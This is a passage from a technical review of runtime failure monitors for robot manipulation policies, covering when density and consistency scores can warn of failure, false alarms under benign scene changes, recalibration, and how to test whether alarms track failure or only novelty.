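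A density score can stay low however long the robot hovers in one pose, since successful rollouts may pass through the same pose. A threshold that varies over time doesn't solve this. The band Xu and colleagues use raises an alarm only when the score is too high, so a robot can stay in a very ordinary pose until time runs out without triggering it. A loop is somewhat easier to detect if it includes an unusual event, such as the gripper closing on nothing, but moving back and forth between familiar poses doesn't raise the score.

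Monitors that check the policy's planned actions can miss stalls too. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) distinguish erratic failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, from task-progression failures, in which its plans are consistent but don't complete the task. In a task-progression failure, the robot might stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues introduced these categories for policies outside their training conditions, but both kinds of failure can also occur in familiar scenes.

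Agia and colleagues use a score called STAC to detect erratic failures. Each action chunk extends beyond the next planning step, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. STAC samples many chunks at each planning step, measures how much consecutive sets differ over the period they share, and adds up these differences over the rollout. It measures consistency, not density. When a robot hovers in place and keeps planning to hover, the plans agree, so the total can grow more slowly than in a success. Agia and colleagues describe task-progression failures as undetectable by STAC.

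They detect these failures with a vision-language model, a general AI model that can answer questions about video. They give it the images so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and ask whether the robot is still on course to finish. One model took an average of 14 seconds to answer. They consider this acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs urgent help, whereas an erratic one may knock something over. Together, the two monitors caught over 97% of failures in their tests and 18% more than either did alone.

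It is also hard to say what a warning before the decisive error would mean for a stall. Podolinsky and colleagues set the failure time at the point where a human operator would take over, or at the end of the rollout if the robot was merely too slow and made no identifiable mistake. In a slow rollout like that, there may be no wrong action for a monitor to detect, because the robot only becomes less likely to finish in time.

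### Smooth execution of the wrong goal

A robot can also fail by doing the wrong task well. When Fei and colleagues asked for butter in a scene where the robot had learned to fetch alphabet soup, it fetched the soup. Every image could have come from a successful rollout of the soup task, and the gripper did nothing unusual.

Whether a density score can catch a robot reaching for the wrong object depends on the reference data. Suppose a robot has learned ten equally common tasks in one kitchen. If the density model is fitted to all ten tasks together, reaching for the soup and reaching for the butter each make up about a tenth of the reference data, so both get familiar scores whatever the instruction was. If the model is fitted only to successful rollouts of the butter task, reaching for the soup is rare, and the score could raise an alarm as soon as the arm clearly heads for the soup, before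 it touches anything.

Including the instruction in the embedding might achieve the same result, because soup movements are unusual with a butter instruction. But if a policy fetches the soup regardless of the instruction, its later features may contain little information about the instruction. A score based on those features would then miss the mismatch as well.

An alarm has to come early when the policy chooses the wrong object. On LIBERO-X, this mistake became apparent after an average of 5.8 seconds, compared with at least 12 seconds for every other common failure mode. Mistakes about the destination leave more time because they became apparent after 14.3 seconds on average. In one simulated rollout, the robot was told to put a bowl in the left compartment of a rack and was about to drop it in the right one. The detector that Podolinsky and colleagues had trained on labelled failures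 raised an alarm before the drop, so the policy's features can contain some early evidence of a wrong goal. We can't tell from one example how often they do, or whether a score fitted only to successes would have found that evidence.

Checking whether a robot's plans are consistent is of little use here, because the robot can consistently plan to reach for the wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues ran their own version of STAC on LIBERO-X, where about half of the failures involved a wrong object or destination. On new rollouts of familiar tasks, its early-detection score was between 21% and 26%, close to the 20% expected from random alarms. This is consistent with STAC missing confident mistakes, but their version sampled only 10 plans per step, compared with 256 in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The score also doesn't separate wrong goals from other failures.

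### An unlucky sample

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and Xu and colleagues name poor sampling as a separate cause of failure. Suppose 95% of the action chunks a policy might generate from a given position lead to a good grasp and 5% miss. Two rollouts can then have the same embedding but different outcomes. A score based on that embedding will be the same for both, even with a better model of the reference data.

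The score is not updated until the robot has carried out part of the chunk. On LIBERO-X, GR00T executes eight actions at a rate of 20 per second before it plans again, so observations are 0.4 seconds apart. If the robot makes the decisive error during that time, such as closing the gripper in the wrong place, the alarm comes too late to prevent it. If the bad chunk only moves the arm slightly off course, later chunks may correct it and prevent the failure.

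A score that also uses the planned actions could respond before the robot moves. Xu and colleagues tested two such scores, which take both the latest observations and the chunk as input and can, in principle, flag a chunk that is unusual for the current scene. But an unusual chunk isn't necessarily bad. Agia and colleagues give the example of a policy that can pass an obstacle on the left or right. If it goes left in nine rollouts out of ten, a plan to go right is rare but just as good.

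Seligmann and colleagues use a fixed noise sample, which makes scores easier to compare, but an unlucky draw then goes undetected until its effects become visible.

A robot can fail because its successive plans are inconsistent, even if each plan is reasonable. If it plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it may drive into it. STAC was designed for this kind of erratic failure and can respond before the collision, while the plans are still changing. But when Xu and colleagues tested it on their simulated tasks, in nearly all settings its alarms came later than the average time a successful rollout took to finish.

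### When a warning can come

The table orders the six kinds of failure by when a density score could first raise an alarm. "Measured" means an experiment recorded when alarms occurred, and "inferred" means the timing follows from how the failure arises.

| Kind of failure | Earliest alarm from a density score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Before the decisive error if the task tolerates more deviation than the demonstrations contain; otherwise after it | Inferred |
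| Wrong goal | Before the robot touches the wrong object if the reference data or features distinguish the tasks; otherwise possibly never | Inferred |
| Unlucky sample | Before the robot moves if the score includes the planned actions and the bad chunk is unusual; otherwise once its effects are visible | Inferred |
| Contact mistake | At the slip or missed grasp, or after it | Measured for a dropped nut and a dropped hammer; inferred for near-miss grasps |
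| Hidden physical property | At the first unexpected motion | Inferred |
| Stall or loop | Possibly never, if every pose is familiar | Inferred |

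## False alarms from harmless novelty

A density score can miss failures in familiar scenes, and in unfamiliar scenes it can raise an alarm on nearly every rollout, including successful ones. A conformal threshold doesn't prevent this, because its bound on false alarms assumes conditions stay the same.

### Why the bound stops applying

The bound holds only if a new success's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. With a new cloth on the table, successes come from a different process, and their peak scores may almost always exceed every calibration score.

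Suppose the peak scores of familiar successes follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. With a large calibration set, the 5% threshold is then about 5.64. The new cloth adds a constant to every peak but doesn't change the robot's actions.

| Amount the cloth adds to each peak | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |

The policy succeeds equally often in all four cases, so the new cloth is a benign shift. But the conformal bound holds only if the scores of successful rollouts also keep the same distribution.

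A weaker bound does survive. Let TV be the total variation distance between the peak scores of successes before and after the change. No event can become more likely by more than TV, so

$$\text{false alarm rate after the change} \le \alpha + \text{TV}.$$

If the cloth moves nearly every peak out of the old range, TV is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Estimating TV also requires successful rollouts with the cloth in place, and anyone who has those could use them to set a new threshold.

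### A bumped camera in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested how well thresholds set from successful rollouts in familiar conditions work when conditions change. In simulation, they raised one camera by 10 cm after step 50 of each rollout, or after step 15 on the shorter can task. They ran one policy 2,000 times per task with the raised camera and a second policy 250 times. The table gives failure rates for three of the four tasks.

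| Task | First policy: familiar | First policy: bumped | Second policy: familiar | Second policy: bumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 2% | 16% | 2% | 5% |
| Passing a hammer | 15% | 37% | 16% | 24% |
| Assembling a frame | 23% | 47% | 18% | 46% |

At a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the bump was benign only for the second policy on the can task. But most rollouts succeeded in every case, so false alarms were still possible on many of them.

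The team calibrated the first policy's thresholds on 747 to 989 familiar successes per task and concluded that these thresholds also worked well after the bump. Their figures for one of their two best scores, RND, allow a partial check. RND trains a network to imitate a second, random network on successful demonstrations, and its score is the size of the imitation error. Xu and colleagues report its weighted accuracy,

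$$\beta \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\beta)(1 - \text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of rollouts that succeeded. With the bumped camera and a target false alarm rate of about 5%, weighted accuracy was 0.85 on the hammer task. Since $\beta$ was 0.63, balanced accuracy must have been between 0.80 and 0.88, which is good, although the false alarm rate could have been as high as 41%. On the frame task, weighted accuracy was 0.51 and $\beta$ was 0.53. That puts balanced accuracy between 0.48 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. The bump isn't the only reason, because RND caught at most half of the failures on the frame task under familiar conditions too.

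### A crumpled towel and a green one

On the real robot, Xu and colleagues changed the scene from the start, using a crumpled towel and a blue spatula in the folding task and a green towel in the spill task. They tried setting thresholds from successes in the familiar setting and from successes in the changed one.

| | Crumpled towel and spatula | Green towel |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts in the changed setting | 29 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
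| Familiar successes used for calibration | 30 | 23 |
| Rollouts used to test the familiar threshold | 50 | 50 |
| Changed-setting successes used for calibration | 17 | 14 |
| Rollouts used to test the changed-setting threshold | 20 | 20 |

The green towel column is for a diffusion policy. A flow-matching policy succeeded with the same towel in 38 of 50 rollouts. The team describe the robot as typically failing with the green towel, but by these counts both policies succeeded in more than half of their rollouts.

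When thresholds were set using successful rollouts in familiar conditions, most scores got worse on the real robot. In some cases the monitor flagged every rollout, so its true negative rate was zero. With the crumpled towel, flagging every rollout would mean 29 false alarms in 50 rollouts.

Bad luck with a small calibration set can't explain this. Suppose the cut-off were the largest of the 23 deviations used to set the width of the towel threshold. The chance that more than half of all similar successes would exceed it is $0.5^{23}$, or about one in eight million. The successes in the changed scenes must have had a different distribution of scores.

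Thresholds calibrated in the changed setting reduced false alarms, but the tests were too small to show by how much. Only 12 of the 20 crumpled-towel test rollouts succeeded, so one false alarm changes the false alarm rate by 8 percentage points. The calibration sets were also too small for the 5% target. The team used 13 successes to set the width of the crumpled-towel threshold and 10 for the green towel. With so few, the lowest false alarm rates conformal prediction can guarantee are 7% and 9%, respectively.

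Xu and colleagues suggest that the real-robot policies were more sensitive to the changes than the simulated policies were to the bump. Timing could also have contributed, since the bump came partway through a rollout, while the towels already looked different in the first image.

### Should a poor success count as a failure?

Xu and colleagues defend these false alarms. Successful rollouts in changed scenes were often slow or jerky, which they say suggests that such rollouts "should potentially be classified as failures". An operator who cares about speed may well agree, and jerky movements near people could be dangerous.

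But relabelling some successes as failures doesn't lower the false alarm rate of a monitor that flags everything. If 20 of the 29 crumpled-towel successes were poor enough to count as failures, the monitor would be right about 41 of the 50 rollouts instead of 21. It would still flag all nine clean successes, so its false alarm rate would remain 100% and its balanced accuracy 0.5. For the defence to work, every flagged success would have to be poor, and the team say only that they often were.

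The reasoning can also become circular if a high score is part of the reason for calling a success poor. Fixing the standard before looking at the scores avoids this. For example, a success could count as slow if it takes longer than 95% of familiar successes. Xu and colleagues also measure jerkiness with SPARC, which is computed from the frequencies in the planned movement. If the density score still flags most of the rollouts that are fast and smooth by these standards, something other than slow or jerky movement is causing the alarms.

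Changed conditions don't always slow a robot down. After the camera bump, the average completion time stayed the same on the can task and rose by only 3% on the hammer task and 5% on the frame task. On the square-nut task, it rose by about 29%, from 151 to 195 steps.

### Calibrating on altered scenes

In SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues deliberately alter the scene and calibrate on the results instead of waiting for conditions to change. Their score comes from a supervised probe rather than a density estimate. The probe is a small network that learns from labelled successes and failures to estimate the risk of failure from a VLA's internal features. The threshold varies over time and is set from successful rollouts, as in Xu and colleagues' method, so it depends on the same assumption.

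SAFECAST adds altered rollouts to the probe's training data, the calibration data or both. In simulation, the alterations are extra objects and three rewordings of each instruction. On the real robot, they also include cluttered backgrounds, new objects and combinations of altered scenes and instructions. For the VLA $\pi_0$ in simulation, SAFECAST added 53 successes and 37 failures from altered conditions to a calibration set of 45 successes and 5 failures from familiar conditions.

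The table gives each detector's average F1 score over target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

| Policy | Alarm on every rollout | Familiar data only | Altered calibration | Altered training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
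| $\pi_0$, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Altering only the calibration data raised F1 by at most 0.04. Altering the training data had a larger effect, especially on the real robot. But F1 is a poor measure of false alarms when failures are common. For $\pi_0$ on the real robot, a monitor that flags every rollout gets an F1 of 0.73, higher than any version of the detector.

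The simulated tests of $\pi_0$ give a clearer view. The policy succeeded in 1,546 of 2,406 altered rollouts and failed in 860. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that nearly all their $\pi_0$ detectors caught every failure at every threshold. When a detector misses nothing, its F1 determines the number of false alarms:

$$\text{false alarms} = 2 \times 860 \times \frac{1 - F_1}{F_1}.$$

At a target false alarm rate of 10%, F1 was 0.807 with familiar data only, 0.880 with altered calibration data and 0.895 with altered data in both places. The corresponding false alarm rates are about 27%, 15% and 13%. (The second rate would be below 15% if that detector missed any failures.) Calibrating on altered scenes therefore removed much of the excess in this case, but the rate was still above the target. The perfect detection rate may be partly due to failed rollouts running to the time limit, which gives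 the score more chances to cross the threshold.

The team also report gains in what they call ROC-AUC, but this measure covers only the part of the curve between the thresholds they tested, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary AUROC. The largest gain, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

More variety didn't reliably help. Detectors that used three kinds of lighting, three tabletop surfaces and two further phrasings of the instructions generally had lower F1 than the version with only extra objects and rewordings.

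### What recalibration costs and what it can't repair

A 5% threshold requires at least 19 successful rollouts. If the policy succeeds in 58% of rollouts, as with the crumpled towel, collecting 19 successes takes about 33 rollouts, of which 14 fail. Someone has to reset the scene and judge the outcome each time, and some of the failures may cause damage. A separate threshold for each of ten settings would take ten times as much work.

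Simulation can save some of this effort. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe for $\pi_0$ entirely in simulation and calibrated it on altered real rollouts. The probe averaged an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated only on real data. Both scores are below the 0.73 that flagging everything would score.

Pooling familiar and altered rollouts avoids separate thresholds, but the bound on false alarms then applies only to the average. If half of all successes come from altered scenes, an overall false alarm rate of 10% could mean 20% in altered scenes and none in familiar ones. The bound also assumes that the robot will encounter the two kinds of scene in the same proportions as in the calibration data.

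A higher threshold also can't separate scores that overlap. Suppose the new cloth in the example adds 2 to each success's peak, giving a mean of 6. Suppose also that failures in the same scene have a mean peak of 7 with the same spread. The old threshold of 5.64 catches 91% of failures but also flags 64% of successes. Raising the threshold to 7.64 brings the false alarm rate back to 5% but reduces the share of failures caught to 26%.

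One statistical remedy is to reweight the old data instead of collecting more, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new conditions. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the most elementary way to estimate a model's risk after its inputs change. For a robot monitor, it works only if some of the calibration rollouts resemble the new conditions. If every calibration rollout used a white or grey towel, reweighting cannot show how the score behaves with a green one.

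A calibration set also cannot include changes that nobody thought of. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may perform worse under changes unlike those they collected, and that SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

### How many alarms are right

How useful an alarm is depends on how often the robot meets novel scenes and how often it fails in them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rollouts, 200 take place in novel scenes. The policy fails in 30% of the novel rollouts and 10% of the familiar ones. The monitor raises an alarm on 85% of novel rollouts and 6% of familiar ones, close to the rates that Zhu and colleagues measured for their classifier of novel starts. Within each group, an alarm is equally likely whether the policy fails or succeeds.

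| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Alarms | 170 | 48 | 218 |
| Alarms on failures | 51 | 4.8 | 55.8 |
| Alarms on successes | 119 | 43.2 | 162.2 |

About 26% of the alarms are right, and the monitor catches 40% of the failures. Only 14% of all rollouts fail, so an alarm carries some information, but only because it helps distinguish novel scenes from familiar ones. Once an operator knows that a scene is novel, an alarm doesn't help predict whether the robot will fail.

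If novelty is harmless and the policy fails in 10% of novel and familiar rollouts alike, only 10% of alarms are correct. The monitor then does no better than raising 218 alarms at random. Most alarms can also be false when novelty is harmful but rare. With the original failure rates and only 50 novel rollouts in 1,000, about 19% of alarms are correct and the monitor catches 17% of failures.

False alarms also use up people's attention. In the original example, a person responds to 218 alarms and finds nothing wrong in 162 of them, so they may start to ignore alarms. If they respond to only half, chosen at random, the share of failures they can prevent falls from 40% to 20%.

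### When stopping pays

Let $q$ be the probability that the rollout will fail, given an alarm. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a failure and $C_S$ the cost of stopping, which includes the operator's time and the delay. If stopping always prevents the failure, letting the robot continue has an expected cost of $q\,C_F$ and stopping costs $C_S$. Stopping therefore pays when

$$q\,C_F > C_S, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{C_F}{C_S} > \frac{1}{q}.$$

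In the example with 200 novel rollouts, $q$ is 0.256, so stopping at every alarm is better than ignoring them all if a failure is more than 3.9 times as bad as a stop. An operator who can tell novel scenes from familiar ones can do better by using a different threshold for each. In a novel scene, stopping is better than continuing if a failure is more than 3.3 times as bad as a stop, with or without an alarm. In a familiar scene, the failure must be more than 10 times as bad.

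Suppose each stop carries a penalty of 1 and each failure a penalty of 5. Never stopping gives a total penalty of $140 \times 5 = 700$. Stopping at every alarm gives 639, with 218 from stops and 421 from missed failures. Stopping in every novel scene and ignoring the alarms gives $200 + 80 \times 5 = 600$. Using the monitor is better than never stopping here, but only because it detects novel scenes, and it does so imperfectly.

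Late alarms change the calculation, because $C_F$ should include only the harm that stopping can still prevent. If a robot has already dropped a glass, an alarm may save some time but can't stop the glass from being dropped. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a drone has to land in an unplanned place.

Xu and colleagues recommend a lower $\alpha$ when false alarms have serious consequences and a higher one when they don't. This is sensible in familiar conditions, but after a shift, $\alpha$ no longer equals the false alarm rate. An operator who set $\alpha$ to 1% could still get an alarm on every successful run.

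### The case for stopping on novelty alone

The stopping rule requires a value for $q$, and nobody has one in a truly new scene. This lack of a value is the best argument for stopping whenever a scene looks unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's environment that affects its learned components, which makes it almost impossible to provide provable safety guarantees.

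The argument is stronger when a failure could cause severe harm, as in one of their examples, a delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a stop, stopping is the better choice whenever $q$ exceeds 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. An operator might have that record for familiar conditions but can't have it for a scene the robot has never entered. In such a scene, novelty is a good reason to stop even if the policy would probably have succeeded.

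However, a robot that fails in 10% of familiar rollouts could not run unattended anywhere at that cost ratio. Stopping only for novelty makes sense if familiar failures are very rare or known to be mild. The second condition may be common, because an operator who has watched a robot drop square nuts for months knows how much harm its usual failures do, while the robot's first failure next to a child could do a different kind of harm.

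Even when the possible harm is moderate, an unknown failure rate can justify caution at first. Suppose an operator considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the first rollout in a new scene. After $n$ successes and no failures, the probability that the next rollout fails is $1/(n+2)$. If a failure is 10 times as bad as a stop, the robot should run unsupervised only after nine successes in a row. Someone has to supervise those nine rollouts, because a robot that always stops in new scenes provides no evidence of whether it can handle them.

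Sinha and colleagues, however, want engineers to judge the competence of the whole robot, including how an unusual input affects its later decisions, rather than to avoid novelty itself. For runtime monitoring, they mainly ask whether information from all of a robot's sensors can reveal that it will perform poorly before a failure occurs. By that standard, stopping a robot because an input is novel is a temporary measure for when nobody can yet tell whether it will perform poorly.

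The third reason to stop is to collect training data. An expert who takes over in an unfamiliar scene can show the policy what to do there, which may be useful even if the policy would have succeeded. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined when the expert should take over. Their monitor is also based on familiarity, measuring how far a VLA's internal features lie outside the main directions of variation in successful demonstrations. When this distance crosses a threshold, an expert finishes the task. They then retrained the policy on the expert's part of the rollout and the original demonstrations.

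The method also adjusts the threshold based on the expert's first actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If no such correction was needed and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the takeover probably came too early, so the method raises it.

In one simulated test, the robot had to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. Zhao and colleagues had a scripted expert take over at six different fixed times, and kept the total number of expert actions the same for each. After retraining, the policy succeeded in 42% of rollouts if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had waited until step 80. The team attributes this to early takeovers using up expert actions on parts of the task that the policy can already do. Takeovers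 can also come too late. In 13 of 15 combinations of task and policy, the team's method led to a higher success rate than the alternatives, including one that waited for signs of failure before calling the expert.

These tests used changes that the policies handled badly. If a policy already works well in a new scene, most expert demonstrations there will be redundant, so knowing whether the novelty is harmless helps even when collecting data.

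## Testing whether an alarm tracks failure or only novelty

Researchers usually test a failure monitor on a mix of familiar and changed scenes. If the policy mostly succeeds in the familiar scenes and mostly fails in the changed ones, a monitor that detects only the change will appear to detect failures very well.

### A test that a novelty detector would pass

Agia and colleagues tested monitors on a simulated task called Cover Object, in which two mobile robots pull a cloth over a box. A rollout succeeds if the cloth covers more than 75% of the box within about 13 seconds. In the changed rollouts, the box was outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, and the robots tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the box. The success rate was 98% in familiar rollouts, 3% in changed rollouts and 56% overall.

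The paper gives rates without counts, but these counts reproduce every rate it reports for the task:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 43 | 1 |
| Changed | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 44 | 34 |

A rule that raises an alarm on every rollout in the changed condition, regardless of what the robot does, would catch 33 of the 34 failures (97%) and raise no alarm on 43 of the 44 successes (98%). No monitor in the experiment did as well. The full system, which combines STAC with a vision-language model, caught 88% of failures and raised no alarm on 89% of successes.

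This doesn't mean those monitors detected only novelty. STAC caught 4 of the 34 failures, whereas a good novelty detector would have caught nearly all of them. But if a monitor did detect only novelty, this test couldn't reveal it.

AUROC has the same problem. It compares every failure with every success, which here makes 34 × 44 = 1,496 pairs.

| Failure | Success | Pairs | Ranking by novelty alone |
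|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Familiar | 1,419 | Right |
| Familiar | Familiar | 43 | Tie |
| Changed | Changed | 33 | Tie |
| Familiar | Changed | 1 | Wrong |

In 95% of the pairs, the failure is more novel than the success. In only one pair is the failure familiar and the success novel, so that ranking by novelty puts them in the wrong order. With each tie counted as half, the rule's AUROC is 0.97.

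Novelty detection also scores above chance when the difference in success rates is smaller. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 familiar rollouts and 50 of 100 changed ones. The same rule catches 50 of the 60 failures and flags 50 of the 140 successes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.74. It falls to 0.5 only if the policy fails equally often in both conditions.

### Splitting the results by condition

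In Close Box, another of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, two robots fold in the three lids of a box, and the changed condition alters the box's size. The policy succeeded in 91% of familiar rollouts and 41% of changed ones, so the changed condition included plenty of successes and failures.

| | Mahalanobis distance on the policy's features | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar successes flagged | 2% | 6% |
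| Changed successes flagged | 100% | 7% |
| All successes flagged | 30% | 6% |
| All failures caught | 94% | 99% |

The Mahalanobis distance flagged every successful run in which the box was resized (second row), as did two similar scores based on general-purpose image networks. From the last two rows alone, the Mahalanobis distance looks like a usable monitor with too many false alarms.

The Mahalanobis alarms also came early. On changed rollouts that failed, the average alarm came 1.6 seconds into a 24-second task, compared with 14.7 seconds for STAC. But the Mahalanobis monitor flagged every changed rollout, so its alarms did not indicate which ones would fail, even though they could look like early predictions in a pooled table.

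The result depends on the task. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped object into a target pose, Agia and colleagues found that distance from familiar features detected failures well. They concluded that novelty happened to correlate with failure in that task.

### Designing a fairer test

A fair test needs successes and failures in every condition. Researchers can usually get both by adjusting the severity of the shift. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* recommends using calibration data to choose the severity, then checking that the test data contain both outcomes.

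With the threshold fixed in advance, researchers can report the share of rollouts flagged in each of four groups: familiar successes, familiar failures, novel successes and novel failures. Novel successes and familiar failures are the most informative, because a novelty detector gets both wrong. Each group also needs enough rollouts, because a monitor that flags none of 30 novel successes could still have a false alarm rate as high as 9.5% on such rollouts, at 95% confidence.

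AUROC is worth computing within each condition as well as on the pooled data, because a rule that flags every novel episode and no familiar one gets exactly 0.5 within each condition. It is also useful to compute AUROC for familiar failures against novel successes, where the same rule gets 0.

To see why all three matter, suppose a score follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every group. Its mean is 0 for familiar successes, 1 for familiar failures, 2 for novel successes and 3 for novel failures. If 10 of 100 familiar rollouts and 50 of 100 novel ones fail, the results are as follows.

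| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Failures against successes within either condition | 0.76 |
| All failures against all successes | 0.85 |
| Familiar failures against novel successes | 0.24 |

The score contains evidence of failure, since 0.76 is well above chance, but the pooled figure overstates that evidence because it includes the effect of novelty. As the last figure shows, novel successes tend to score higher than familiar failures, so no single threshold will work well. An operator who can tell the conditions apart could set a threshold for each.

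Trials within a single changed condition can still differ in novelty and difficulty. In Cover Object, a box placed far outside the usual range may be both more novel and harder to reach than one placed just outside it. A score that measures only novelty could then rank failures above successes even within that condition.

The strictest control is to repeat the same start many times. A policy that samples its actions at random may succeed in some attempts and fail in others. Because the starting scene is identical each time, its novelty can't explain a difference in alarm scores between successes and failures. A simulator can restore the start exactly, but on a real robot a person can only approximate it.

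Rollout length is another confounder, because a failed rollout often runs until the time limit. Römer and colleagues compared scores summed over the whole rollout with scores from a sliding window. Summing over the whole rollout could raise accuracy, but the alarms came much later, and the method did much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes. They concluded that it detects failures mainly by their length. Agia and colleagues also sum all their scores over the rollout, including STAC, so some of STAC's success on Close Box may come from length. A simple check is to test a timer that raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted longer than most successes.

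### Römer and colleagues' four groups

Römer and colleagues tested whether monitoring scores can separate failures from harmless novelty. They used three simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, each with a different change in conditions. The data for PushT and PushChair came from Agia and colleagues. The table gives approximate numbers of test rollouts, calculated from the reported success rates.

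| Task | What changed | Familiar: successes / failures | Changed: successes / failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: push two blocks into boxes of matching colours | Block sizes, box positions | 89 / 11 | 171 / 129 |
| Stacking: place a block in a target area | Block sizes, target location | 120 / 80 | 216 / 384 |
| PushT: push a T-shaped object into a target pose | Shape and size of the object | 60 / 90 | 44 / 106 |
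| Pretzel (real): fold a rope into a pretzel | Starting position and twist of the rope | None | 10 / 10 |
| PushChair (real): push a chair under a table | Starting pose of the chair | None | 13 / 7 |

In Stacking, the team trained the policy to stack three blocks. Few rollouts completed the stack, especially after the changes, so the team counted a rollout as a success once one block was in the target area.

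They expected a good score to rise in this order:

$$\text{familiar success} \le \text{novel success} < \text{familiar failure} \le \text{novel failure}.$$

The middle inequality matters most, because a score that measures only novelty would reverse it. The team tested several scores, including these four:

- PCA-kmeans is the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, computed here from successful rollouts.
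- RND-OE is a version of RND, the imitation-error score that Xu and colleagues also tested, fitted to embeddings from successful rollouts.
- logpZO is the flow-matching score that Xu and colleagues introduced.
- ACE, or action-chunk entropy, samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures how widely they scatter.

ACE divides space into small cells and counts how many of the sampled gripper positions fall into each. If $p_c$ is the share in cell $c$, the entropy at one future step is

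$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

and the score adds up $E$ over all the steps in the chunk. If half the samples pass an obstacle tightly on the left and half tightly on the right, two cells hold everything and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. A choice between two clear plans therefore scores low, although the variance between the plans may be large.

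Römer and colleagues divided each score by a conformal band threshold and plotted the average for each group. With RND-OE and ACE, familiar failures clearly scored higher on average than novel successes, as the team had hoped. The gap was wider for RND-OE than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO, and wider for ACE than for STAC. In general, action-based scores separated failures from successes less than observation-based scores did.

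The familiar groups come only from the simulated tasks, because the real-robot tests included no familiar rollouts. The mix of tasks also differs between the groups. PushT supplied about half of the familiar failures but only about a tenth of the novel successes. If a score ran high on PushT for some other reason, averages that didn't weight the tasks equally would overstate the gap between those two groups.

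### From average scores to alarms

The team then measured how well each score worked as an alarm. They averaged the results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, then over the five tasks.

| Score | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 |
| RND-OE | 89% | 55% | 0.67 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 |
| ACE | 92% | 44% | 0.74 |

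These figures may somewhat overstate performance, because the team chose each score's window length and type of threshold by how well they worked on the same five tasks. RND-OE did slightly worse than logpZO here, although it had the wider gap between novel successes and familiar failures.

PCA-kmeans is the clearest example of how average scores can mislead. Römer and colleagues note that its average scores for failures and successes were far apart, yet its true negative rate was only 0.24. One reason is that a single high score is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose a successful rollout has 47 planning steps, the average length in Sorting, and its score has an independent 3% chance of crossing the threshold at each step. The chance of finishing without an alarm is $0.97^{47}$, or about 24%, even if the average score is far below the threshold. Real scores at neighbouring steps are correlated,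 so this calculation only illustrates how widely separated averages can coexist with a low true negative rate.

The threshold matters too, because the plotted averages use the conformal band, while the PCA-kmeans alarms used the step-by-step threshold, which is usually lower. On Sorting, these alarms flagged 80% of the 260 successes, or 208 rollouts. Only 171 of the successes were novel, so PCA-kmeans must have flagged at least 37 of the 89 familiar ones, or 42%. By the same reasoning, it flagged at least 70% of the familiar successes on PushT, so harmless novelty can't explain all of its false alarms on either task.

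On the real robots, PCA-kmeans behaved more like a detector of unusual starts. It flagged every PushChair rollout, and its alarms on failures came almost immediately. In Pretzel, it flagged all ten failures, after an average of 1% of the time limit. Two of those failures came from twisting the rope, which changes how the rope bends but isn't visible at the start. The problem appears only after the robot puts down one end, so something else almost certainly triggered the alarms on those two rollouts.

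We can also compare each score with the rule that flags every changed rollout. On the simulated tasks, the balanced accuracies are:

| | Sorting | Stacking | PushT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every changed rollout | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RND-OE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| logpZO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| ACE | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

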